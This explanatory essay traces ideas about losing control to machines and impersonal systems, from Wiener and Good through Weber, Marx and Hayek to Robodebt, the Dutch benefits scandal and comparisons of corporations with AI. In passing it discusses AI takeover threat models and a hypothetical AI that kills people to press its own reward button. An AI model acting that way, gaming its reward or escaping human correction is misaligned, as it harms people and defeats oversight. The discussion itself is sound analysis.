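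In 1960 Norbert Wiener used slavery again, this time to argue that machines could come to control their owners. Owners want a slave to be intelligent enough to help them but also obedient, and the two are not fully compatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines became more capable, he argued, the domination by machines that Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

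The comparison of machines to slaves therefore covers both the fear for jobs and the fear of losing control. The slave who undercuts free workers is cheap and obedient, while the slave who manages his master is intelligent and disobedient. A machine that takes over judgement might resemble either, or might become like the second after years of being like the first. The analogy doesn't show that a machine would become disobedient, because Greek slaves had wishes of their own before anybody bought them, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a more capable machine would acquire wishes too. David Thorstad criticises the modern takeover argument for much the same gap.

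### Governing machines

Wiener had taken Butler less seriously in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he called Butler's statements "rather incisive figures of speech than scientific remarks" and said that the danger comes from what people do with machines. The checkers program may have changed his mind. In 1954 he still thought it was too early to design a chess machine that learned from experience, but by 1960 he was writing about a checkers program that beat its maker.

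In 1954 Norbert Wiener discussed an idea from Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed his book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in 1948. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, which would collect information about production, markets and public opinion and work out the state's best move. The state would become the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everybody else a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. Wiener thought this machine far too crude to rule anyone by itself, but he feared that a small group would use it to control everyone else. He also feared that politicians might govern without the machine, using techniques as indifferent to people as if a machine had invented them.

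This reasoning led Wiener to his remark about machines of flesh and blood. He thought that once an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little that they are human. The sociologist Max Weber had compared bureaucracy to a machine decades before, but Wiener applied his own test for automatic machinery to it. By that test, a corporation that efficiently pursues a badly chosen aim is as dangerous as the monkey's paw, because it too delivers what was asked for even when that isn't what people wanted.

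*God and Golem* adds a motive for handing over decisions that is unrelated to cheap food and clothing: people like to avoid responsibility. Wiener's examples include giving blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad so that none of them need know who fired the fatal shot. Wiener expected the official who launched the next nuclear war to ease his conscience by blaming a supposedly objective machine that he couldn't fully understand. This motive doesn't depend on competition, so a civil service with no rivals might still give its hardest decisions to a computer.

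### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, which could do the same. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

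Butler relied on people to improve the machines, which limited the pace to what people could manage, whereas Good's machines do the improving themselves. Good's conclusion depends on an assumption he didn't defend, that each round of improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If better designs get harder to find faster than the designers get smarter, progress slows and there is no explosion.

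Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, on the condition, as Gizmodo points out, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers on AI often omit this condition, and they also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. Good was therefore recommending the machine, while admitting that people might have to ask it how to control it. James Barrat took up the problem in his book *Our Final Invention*. Roanoke College quotes his warning that control of such a machine "isn't a given".

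Nick Bostrom also quotes Good's passage in *Superintelligence*, including its condition, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites Wiener's 1960 article. Butler therefore influenced present concern about AI, mainly through Turing and Wiener. But the later writers kept his conclusion without much of his reasoning. His reasoning about dependence, competition and gradual consent more closely resembles the argument for gradual disempowerment, though its proponents may not have taken it from him.

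### Steam engines and AI

In 1872, Butler's treatise was mostly right about people and mostly wrong about machines, though several of its claims about machines have since come true.

| Claim in the treatise | Steam engines in 1872 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve much faster than people do | True | True |
| People can't easily give machines up | True | True of computers, and becoming true of AI |
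| Competition punishes those who don't adopt better machines | True | True |
| Machines will hear, speak and respond without a person in between | False | True |
| Machines can deal with unfamiliar situations | False | True of many, though not reliably |
| Machines make better machines | Only as tools in people's hands | Increasingly true of software |
| Machines have interests of their own | False | Disputed |
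| Machines will go on needing people | True | True for now |

The treatise was right that steam engines were improving quickly, but they were improving at turning coal into motion. Its best evidence of anything like intelligence was the governor, a device that lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast. A governor corrects one kind of disturbance, and a hundred years of improvement would only have made it better at correcting that one. Rapid progress is a reason to expect machines to take control only if it is in abilities that control requires. AI systems are improving at planning, persuading and writing programs, so Butler's emphasis on speed is more relevant to them than to the engines he had in mind.

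He also pictured one locomotive whistling to another, which gets out of the way only because its driver has heard the whistle. The treatise predicts that one day the driver's ears won't be needed. This was fantasy in 1872, but computers now constantly exchange messages and act on them without anybody listening, and Wiener's worry about late correction applies directly to them.

The claim about interests remains the least certain. The treatise's line about machines, "they serve that they may rule", presents the outcome of human competition as if it were the engines' plan. A steam engine had no plan, so the people who depended on it were really depending on mine owners, railway companies and each other. An AI agent does pursue goals, at least in the sense that it chooses steps towards them and changes course when a step fails. Proponents and critics of the takeover argument disagree about whether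 it would pursue goals that nobody gave it, and at people's expense.

AI may make false the treatise's most comforting claim, that machines would always need people to feed them, mend them and help them breed. Those who welcomed domestication expected kind treatment for this reason. The assumption was safe when an engine stopped within hours if nobody shovelled coal. In his 1863 letter, Butler had allowed that it might not last, since machines would depend on people only until they could reproduce without them. AI still needs people to mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations, but companies are trying to automate that work too.

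## What did critics mean when they said that the economy or the bureaucracy runs itself?

Critics who said this meant that a market or a ministry carried on in much the same way whoever was in it, because people who acted differently would lose their business, their job or their livelihood. They disagreed about what put people in this position. Few of them thought that a market or a ministry had a mind. The economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that nobody directed the market, but he thought this was the best thing about it.

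### Why owners keep expanding

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), compared two ways of using money. A farmer who sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money has what he wanted and can stop. A merchant who buys cotton for £100 and resells it for £110 has no such stopping point. His £110 differs from his £100 only in amount, so his reason for increasing the first sum applies equally to the second. Marx wrote the merchant's sequence as M—C—M′, for money, commodity and more money, and concluded that the circulation of capital "has therefore no limits".

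In the German text, Marx called value in this process an "automatic subject". In the older English translation, value "assumes an automatically active character". He also credited it with an "occult quality" of adding value to itself, which suggests that he was partly describing an illusion. He himself explained profit by arguing that workers produce more than their employers pay them for.

The formula doesn't explain why a rich merchant can't simply retire. In a later chapter, Marx wrote that the capitalist alone divides his profit between spending and investment, as "his deliberate act". But he argued that competition subjects the capitalist to "external coercive laws", so he has to keep extending his capital "in order to preserve it". Suppose two mill owners each have £10,000 and make 10 per cent a year. One spends his profit and the other reinvests it. After ten years the second has nearly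 £26,000, and can buy bigger and newer machines that let him sell more cheaply. The first still has £10,000 but may no longer be able to sell his cloth at a profit.

Neither owner has to be greedy for this to happen. Marx did think capitalists were greedy, but he attributed their greed to a social mechanism in which the capitalist is "but one of the wheels", whereas he saw a miser's greed as only a personal quirk. Butler put the same pressure at the centre of "The Book of the Machines" five years later. The pressure is weaker than Marx suggested when a firm has a patent or no close rivals, because its owners can then live on the profits for a long time.

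Workers experience the compulsion differently. In notes from February 1858, later published in the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote that an automatic system sets the pace in a fully mechanised factory, and workers serve "merely as its conscious linkages". These pages are now known as the "Fragment on Machines", a title from a 1964 Italian translation. *Marx against Marx* objects to the title because Marx was writing about the connected system of machinery, not individual machines.

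Marx also explained how workers reach this point. Employers divide a craft into simpler and simpler motions until a machine can perform them, and he saw this as the reason workers fought against machinery. The worker's power passed to the owner in the form of a machine that the worker could see and touch. Competition limited what the owner could do with his mill, but he still kept the profit and was less powerless than his workers.

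### Officials and the people they serve

Max Weber thought that bureaucracy spread because it worked. In a debate in Vienna, Weber (1909) said its technical superiority was as clear as that of machine tools over manual work. He gave his reasons in *Economy and Society*, published after his death; *The Anthropology of the State* reprints the chapter on bureaucracy. He argued that trained, salaried officials who work from files and general rules are faster and more predictable than local gentlemen who govern in their spare time. Businesses want predictable courts and offices, and large firms organise themselves as bureaucracies too.

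Weber wrote that bureaucracy, once established, is among the social structures "which are the hardest to destroy". Everybody comes to depend on its services, and only its own staff have the training to provide them. The official depends on it too, because he has no other income, and he can't start or stop the machinery himself. He may object to an order he thinks wrong, but if his superior insists, his professional honour requires him to carry it out as if he agreed with it. He also doesn't own what he works with. Weber gave the example of Russian soldiers in the First World War, most of whom no longer wanted to fight but had to, because other people controlled their food and supplies.

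Weber's *Parliament and Government in Germany* (1918) calls bureaucracy a "living machine". He thought that bureaucracy and the lifeless machines of the factory were together building "the housing of that future serfdom", to which people might have to submit if they came to value only efficient administration. Wiener's later remark about organisations that use people as cogs belongs to the same tradition.

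Weber said that the living machine is "easily made to work for anybody who knows how to gain control", which is almost the opposite of saying that it chooses its own aims. An occupying army only has to replace the top officials. Bismarck had made his ministers completely dependent on him, and was surprised to see them carry on undisturbed when he resigned.

Whoever is at the top has difficulty knowing what the officials are doing. A minister is an amateur facing experts, and the experts protect their advantage by keeping secrets. Weber was careful not to overstate the power this gives them, noting that slaves had been indispensable to some economies without having any power there. His remedies were a parliament strong enough to produce leaders who took personal responsibility, and a private economy separate from the state. He thought a state that took over all industry would merge the public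 and private bureaucracies, which otherwise check each other, and leave workers with nobody to appeal to.

The philosopher Hannah Arendt was more concerned with who is responsible for a decision. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", and in *On Violence* (1970) "a tyranny without a tyrant". One official writes a rule, another records the facts, and a third applies the rule to the facts. Each can truthfully say that the result was somebody else's decision. People harmed by a bureaucracy may only be referred to another office, with no king they could try to persuade or overthrow.

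Arendt did not accept this as an excuse for the officials. Writing after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, she argued that a court should ask a man who calls himself a cog why he became one and why he stayed. On her view, "nobody" describes how the system appears to the people under it, but an investigator may still be able to find out who did what.

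### Markets without a planner

Karl Polanyi, an economic historian, argued that the market had a more deliberate origin. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he defined a commodity as something produced for sale. Labour doesn't fit this definition, because it is part of a person's life, and nobody has children in order to supply the labour market. But an economy regulated only by prices has to treat labour as if it were a commodity. When demand for cloth falls, a merchant can store his cloth until the price recovers, but a weaver can't wait for his wage to recover if it no longer buys enough food.

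Earlier societies had limited this danger with customs, guild rules and poor relief. At Speenhamland in 1795, magistrates decided that a labourer should have at least three shillings a week when a large loaf cost a shilling, and more as the price of bread rose, with the parish making up any shortfall. Polanyi dated England's competitive labour market from 1834, when Parliament restricted such relief, so he wrote that "laissez-faire was planned". He thought the demand for factory laws, unions and tariffs that followed was unplanned, and came from all sorts of people trying to protect themselves. In his account, a market runs itself only under rules that a government has made and continues to enforce.

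In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asked what a planner would have to know to do better than the market. He imagined that a source of tin disappears, or that somebody finds a valuable new use for tin. The price rises, so manufacturers who have never heard of the cause use less tin, and suppliers of substitutes produce more. Then the substitutes become more expensive, and their users economise too. Much of the knowledge a planner would need is local and temporary, such as which ship is sailing half empty this week, and would be out of date before a ministry could collect it. Hayek called this coordination a marvel, and thought people would have admired it more if somebody had designed it.

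Hayek also made a political argument in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that the alternative to submitting to impersonal market forces was submitting to the "arbitrary power of other men". He later argued that calling a market's distribution of income unjust makes no sense, because nobody intends it. Arendt found bureaucracy frightening because it left nobody to blame, but Hayek thought that having nobody to blame for market outcomes meant that nobody was giving you orders. The difference is partly in their examples, since someone turned away by one employer can try another, while a benefits claimant usually has only one office to go to.

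Hayek's argument is convincing about tin, but it doesn't address Polanyi's worry about the weaver. Prices reflect what people can pay as well as what they need, so a market can use everyone's knowledge very well while a man with nothing to sell goes hungry. Hayek accepted this and favoured a minimum income outside the market. He also thought people should choose the general rules of property and contract with care. Both men believed that a society could control the rules that produce prices and wages even if it didn't control particular prices and wages.

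### When means decide ends

Jacques Ellul doubted that control over the rules would last. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, he argued that once people can measure how well different methods work, they no longer have a choice between them. If one method scores four and another scores three, anybody who prefers the second will have to give way. He also argued that each method creates problems that call for further methods, as cars led to traffic lights, parking rules and driving tests.

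But somebody must decide what to count before anyone can say that four is more than three. An engineer who counts vehicles per hour will recommend a wider road, while a resident who counts the children walking to school may want a narrower one. Ellul's argument is better as a claim about which measure people tend to use. Here they are likely to use vehicles per hour, because vehicles are easy to count and the highways department already has the figures.

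In *Autonomous Technology*, Langdon Winner described how organisations come to change their aims to suit their equipment, which he called "reverse adaptation". Large technical organisations influence their regulators, persuade the public to need what they already produce, and look for a new mission when the old one ends. A space agency that has reached the Moon still has its engineers and launch pads, and its managers will propose somewhere else to go. This explanation requires only that employees want to keep their jobs and contractors want to keep their contracts. It is easier to test than Ellul's, because some organisations do close when their work is finished.

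### Treating a system as a person

The obvious objection to all these writers is that they treat human choices as a thing with a will. The sociologist Philip Abrams, whose argument *The Anthropology of the State* summarises, warned against believing in a state that exists behind the actual agencies and politicians. He thought the idea hid what they do. Seymour Melman objected to talk of runaway weapons systems for much the same reason. Weber agreed in principle, and insisted that any statement about "the state" must be explained by what individual people do.

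One way to test the charge is to restate each claim without the thing that has a will, and see whether anything is left.

| Claim | Restated in terms of people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital has to grow | Owners who don't reinvest lose business to those who do | Firms that pay out all their profits last as long as their rivals |
| Bureaucracy is a living machine | Officials depend on their posts, and the public depends on officials | Ministers can close or redirect offices with little disruption |
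| The market rules society | People without property have to accept whatever wage is on offer | Workers can refuse a low wage and still live |
| Means decide ends | Staff and suppliers look for new uses for what they already have | Organisations shrink once their original job is done |
| Nobody rules | Each official can refer a complaint to somebody else | Injured people can find someone who has the power and the duty to help |
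| The market knows more than a planner | People act on what they know, and their buying and selling changes prices | Planners without prices allocate goods just as well |

Each claim still has content after the change, but some of the evidence in the last column certainly exists, so most of the claims are true only in some places and to some degree. The change removes the suggestion of a single purpose. Mill owners who each expand to keep up with the others have no common plan, and may all regret the result if they produce more cloth than they can sell. Whether some organisations have aims beyond those of their members is a separate question, which arises more naturally for a corporation than for a market.

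The restated claims also make it easier to see who benefits, which matters because a harmful system that persists may simply suit somebody. If a particular group is in charge, results should follow its wishes, and should change when its wishes change or other people take its place. In a real loss of control, even the people who gain most from the system would be unable to get something they wanted from it.

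Marx reported in *Capital* that in 1863 twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked for a law to limit children's working hours because competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. Parliament extended the factory laws to the potteries the next year. The owners had lost control individually, but an Act of Parliament was enough to restore it. The case would have been more serious if Parliament had wanted to act but held back for fear that the trade would move abroad. It would have been worse still if every country had agreed to act and then found that people could no longer live without the system they wanted to stop. The best evidence that people have lost control of a system is therefore that they tried hard to stop it and failed. Its survival shows little if nobody with the power to stop it has tried.

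### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looks at first like an automated system that nobody controlled. It was meant to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but tax records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The program divided that sum evenly between the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had declared.

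Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, and reported all of this correctly. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the program would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, she would receive a debt notice, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

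Officers had compared these records before, but only used a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year they checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files by asking recipients and, if necessary, employers what had happened. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), whose overview the Tasmanian Times reprinted, describes how the new scheme took officers out of most cases. The scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, and was the main part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion. In Hayek's terms, it saved money by no longer collecting local knowledge. An annual total doesn't show when somebody was out of work, which officers had learned by asking.

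The designers had good reason to expect trouble. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, according to the extracts in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online system.

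The government missed several chances to correct the error. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be lawful. A February 2015 memorandum told ministers that the scheme would need legislation, but the next month's Cabinet paper didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. Around Christmas 2016, newspapers reported many wrongly calculated debts, and one reported a young man's suicide, but ministers kept defending the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and found in April 2017 that it complied with the law. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, notes that numerous tribunal decisions against averaging didn't stop it either. A tribunal could cancel the debt in the case it was hearing, but the department kept averaging other people's income.

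Automating Robodebt did not affect whether people could stop it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* relates the commission's finding that once staff had coded the rules, the system "would stay in place until the rules were changed" by people. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone, and later that month the Federal Court ruled against it. In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts and settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts (The New Daily, 2023). *Accountability and justice* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 were pursued for almost A$752 million.

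A judge and a royal commission have since considered how much individuals were to blame. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they had known the scheme was unlawful. "Given a choice between a stuff-up (even a massive one) and a conspiracy", he said, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission was harsher in 2023. It found dishonesty and collusion, and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

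The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had misled colleagues in the other department in 2015 by telling them that the scheme wouldn't use averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official in that other department, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. It accepted that Wilson had at first believed averaging had been dropped from the plan, whereas the Royal Commission had thought it "not credible" that anybody closely involved believed this.

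Robodebt was therefore closer to rule by particular people than to rule by nobody. Ministers wanted savings, managers pressed their staff to deliver them, and two officials misled people who might have intervened. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed a rushed timetable and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. Most of the staff were probably following instructions, and people who received a letter with no telephone number must still have seen rule by nobody. Automation contributed by letting the department apply a bad rule thousands of times a week without the officers who used to check each case.

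### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Arendt's description fits the Dutch case better. The tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document only €1,200 of her €1,500 share might have to repay all €10,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials often refused a normal repayment plan to parents they classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

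Politicians had demanded a tougher approach after it emerged in 2013 that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to claim benefits fraudulently. Investigators began to treat everyone who used a suspected childminding agency as a likely fraudster, and in one case stopped payments to about 300 families in and around Eindhoven. Officials used a risk-scoring program to help choose which applications to check, and one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using citizenship in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

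Staff believed that the law required them to reclaim everything, and for years the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the administration, advised that the administration had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers didn't follow the advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the handling of the same case that August. The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws, with the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then spent years getting documents out of the government.

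In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the law did allow officials to reclaim a proportionate amount. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax administration and the courts. The government resigned the following month. It had already promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. Early estimates put the number of such parents at about 26,000, but it later passed 40,000.

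Members of parliament had passed a harsh law and could expect judges to soften it. Officials applied it in the harshest way and could point to the judges who approved. The judges thought they were respecting what parliament had decided. Some officials did withhold information, but the injustice didn't depend on a lie the way Robodebt did, because each of the people responsible could rely on somebody else.

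Neither country had lost control in the stronger sense. The Dutch judges needed only to read an existing law differently, and the Australian government stopped using averages within months of receiving clear legal advice. In both cases, most of the people who forced the change were outside the department, and they had to understand the rule before they could challenge it. A journalist could show what was wrong with averaging with one person's payslips. The Dutch repayment rule was nearly as simple, but the risk-scoring program was much harder to examine from outside, and its part in the scandal came out later.

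## Are corporations already a kind of artificial intelligence, and is fear of AI a fear of them?

A corporation can own property, sign contracts and pursue a goal for longer than any of its employees will live. Several writers have concluded that people already share the world with artificial agents, and some think the fear of intelligent machines is really a fear of companies. Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" in 1651. The political theorist David Runciman took up this idea in *The Handover* (2023), which describes modern states and corporations as decision-making machines that people built to do things individuals can't. For example, a state can keep repaying a loan after everyone who negotiated it has died. Runciman thinks these machines helped people become richer and live longer, but he worries that they may need people less once they can use AI.

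### Slow AIs

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) starts from a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A company qualifies because it reads its sales figures and changes its prices, but under so broad a definition a thermostat might qualify too. His better evidence is that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Jobs and the company had been the same agent. Kuipers accepts that some managers beat another in a struggle for power, but he compares their struggle to the competition between nerve cells that determines what a person does.

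Kuipers also thought that companies acquire a drive to survive without anybody designing it. Those that don't accumulate and protect wealth disappear, much as Marx's mill owner loses his business if he doesn't reinvest. A company can't feel shame or guilt, so it has no conscience of its own. Kuipers thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, and was more concerned that companies might subjugate people without driving them extinct, as people have done with dairy cows.

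The following year, Tim Maly made a similar comparison in a blog post called *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. He had been reading about an imaginary AI that wants people to press a button whenever it answers correctly, and eventually kills them and presses the button itself. Maly suggested that profit had worked like the button. In his account, companies could for a long time earn it mostly by making things that improved people's lives, but some then became powerful enough to change the world to suit themselves instead. He admitted that the idea needed "about a million caveats".

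The best-known version comes from the novelist Charles Stross (2017), who told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let people register a company for a fee. He argued that companies have different stated goals, such as brewing beer or selling insurance, but all need revenue to stay in business. This applies the takeover argument's idea of instrumental convergence to companies. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their stated goal, but sometimes find it easier to change the law in their favour.

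### When a group is an agent

The philosopher List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets a stricter test than the textbook. An agent must have something that works like beliefs, something that works like goals, and the ability to act on both. List argues that companies and states pass because social scientists can't explain their behavior without attributing beliefs and goals to them. Economists predict a firm's prices by assuming that it seeks profit, and seldom need to know who its directors are. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail the test because treating them as one agent explains nothing.

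In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Philip Pettit argued, partly from results about voting, that "the company wants profit" is more than a short way of saying that its managers do. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a plant only if there is enough demand, the site is safe and the company can afford it.

| | Enough demand? | Safe site? | Affordable? | Build the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
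| First director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the plant itself, they unanimously reject it, even though the company has just accepted every condition for building it. If they let their votes on the conditions decide, the company builds a plant that every director thinks is a mistake. A company that bases its decisions on its stated reasons will therefore sometimes take a position that none of its members holds. Three people in a room would notice this and talk it over. In a large company, the marketing, safety and finance departments may each answer one question, and possibly nobody answers all three.

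A market would probably fail List's test, because it has no procedure for forming a view or choosing a goal, and economists explain prices through the aims of buyers and sellers. Writers who compare AI with corporations often extend the comparison to capitalism as a whole, as Maly did, but a court can fine a company or break it up and cannot do either to a market.

List describes group agents as AI systems that run on social rather than electronic hardware. This is reasonable as long as one remembers that his definition of an agent is broad enough to include a parish council.

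### Companies and AI systems compared

Companies are slow, and governments still struggle to keep up with them. Stross pointed out that Uber had been spreading for eight years by the time the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. An AI system can make thousands of decisions before a committee can meet, so Wiener's warning about late correction applies to it much more strongly.

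AI systems are also much easier to copy than companies. Anyone can register a new company, but Kuipers notes that most of a company's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its staff, so a new branch has to hire and train people. An AI system is a file that a second computer can run with all its abilities intact. A dangerous system can therefore multiply quickly, and every copy has the same faults. Copying also helps developers make systems safer, because they can put one copy through thousands of trials before releasing the others and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Regulators have never been able to do this with companies, so they can't test whether a failed bank would have survived under a different board.

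A company can do more work than any person and combine many kinds of expertise. But on a problem that people can't divide up, it is seldom much cleverer than its cleverest employee, and Kuipers thought that companies depended on individuals for imagination. Regulators, rivals and journalists can hire people who are just as clever. If an AI system could out-think every person on the subjects that matter for gaining power, they could not hire anyone to match it.

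It is harder to judge how much corporations and AI systems differ in unity of purpose. Stross admitted that real companies, unlike the imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips, also try to expand and to satisfy whoever is running them. Within a company, managers pursue promotions and departments compete for money. An AI system could be more single-minded, which would be good if it had the right aim and very bad otherwise. But training might also leave it with several conflicting aims.

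The most important difference is that companies are made of people. List says that people constitute a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist, and it may then operate "with little or no human input". A company can act only through people, who can refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. This protection often fails, as Sandra Palmen and Weber's Russian soldiers found, but it should work best in the most extreme cases. A company that set out to kill everyone would need help from people who would die too, and it would lose all its customers. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would not depend on people in this way.

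Unlike companies, which own property, hire lobbyists and sue governments, an AI system has no legal standing of its own. List thinks that sufficiently autonomous AI systems might one day hold limited rights and bear responsibility, as companies do. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, yet the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. A similar gap in responsibility might arise if an AI system caused such a disaster even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, answers that the analogy fails, because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to people. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing.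 For both safety and justice, it seems better not to give AI systems legal standing.

### One comparison, three conclusions

Some people find the comparison reassuring because, if companies and states are artificial agents more powerful than any individual, people have lived with such agents for centuries and mostly prospered. This is good evidence that a powerful agent need not be fatal. But companies needed workers and customers throughout, and they grew slowly enough for governments to write company law, safety rules and tax codes. The record is therefore most informative about AI systems that are similarly slow and dependent on people, which are not the ones that worry Carlsmith.

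Stross and Maly concluded the opposite, that people have already failed to align the artificial agents they have. Stross's main example was the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries. He said that traffic accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of the effort to sell cars. He also said that companies capture their regulators because the people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it have usually worked in it.

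The car is a poor example of an agent pursuing a goal that nobody shares, because most people who buy cars want them. Cars have also become safer. Stross noted that brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, and he credited regulation with the later addition of seat belts and crumple zones. People can therefore correct powerful companies from outside, though incompletely and often decades late. That is more encouraging than Stross's conclusion, but it is a bad precedent for any system whose first serious mistake might be irreversible. When he gave the talk, Stross said he did not know how people should regulate new technologies when existing methods had proved inadequate for companies.

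Others conclude that regulating companies is the real task. Kuipers wanted society to define corporations' responsibilities as carefully as it has defined people's, and argued that American law already lets directors consider workers and neighbours if they can justify it in terms of shareholders' long-term interests. Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in lawsuits against AI companies, presents a more recent version of this view in *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026). He argues that AI will gradually corrode democracy by concentrating wealth even if it works exactly as intended, and that talk of killer robots hides this. His example, borrowed from Langdon Winner, is an expensive mechanical tomato harvester that never malfunctioned but cut the number of Californian tomato growers from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

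Companies build most AI, so controlling AI will probably require regulating companies. The rules would depend on the danger, however. Breaking up a monopoly would spread the profits from a harvester more widely, but it wouldn't stop an AI system that its owner couldn't control. It could even increase that danger by adding competitors who are in a hurry.

### Large models as social technologies

All these writers treat both companies and advanced AI as agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this is the wrong way to see the models behind today's AI. They compare these models with markets, bureaucracies and print, which let people use information that others have gathered. In Hayek's example, the price of tin condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know and loses most of the detail. A large model does something similar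 with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

On this view, people imagine an agent behind the chatbot for the same reason they talk about what the market wants. Farrell and colleagues do not conclude that models are harmless. They point out that central banks reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 crisis was building. They expect people to argue about large models as they have about markets and bureaucracies, including over who gains, who loses work and whether everything becomes more alike.

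This explains well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that models aren't agents. A social technology can also be an agent, as a government department is. The argument is weaker still now that developers give models tools and tasks. An AI agent can look for a fault in a program, record what it finds and try something else when a repair fails, which comes close to meeting List's three conditions. Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be more like agents, but thought that making large models bigger would not produce them. In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". But a system can pursue goals that people give it without being self-motivated, like the one that bankrupts the bottle manufacturer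 in Wiener's example.

### Chiang's argument and Alexander's reply

In the same month as Stross's talk, another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, tried to explain why technology executives were afraid of AI. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries, keeps improving itself and finally covers the earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) observed that every technology start-up would like to grow the same way, exponentially and until it has destroyed its competitors. He argued that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician proving theorems nobody understands, and that executives imagine a ruthless monopolist because they behave like one. He thought their fears were probably genuine, but that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".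 Boing Boing (2017) made a slightly different suggestion, that executives are projecting onto computers their fear of the companies they nominally command.
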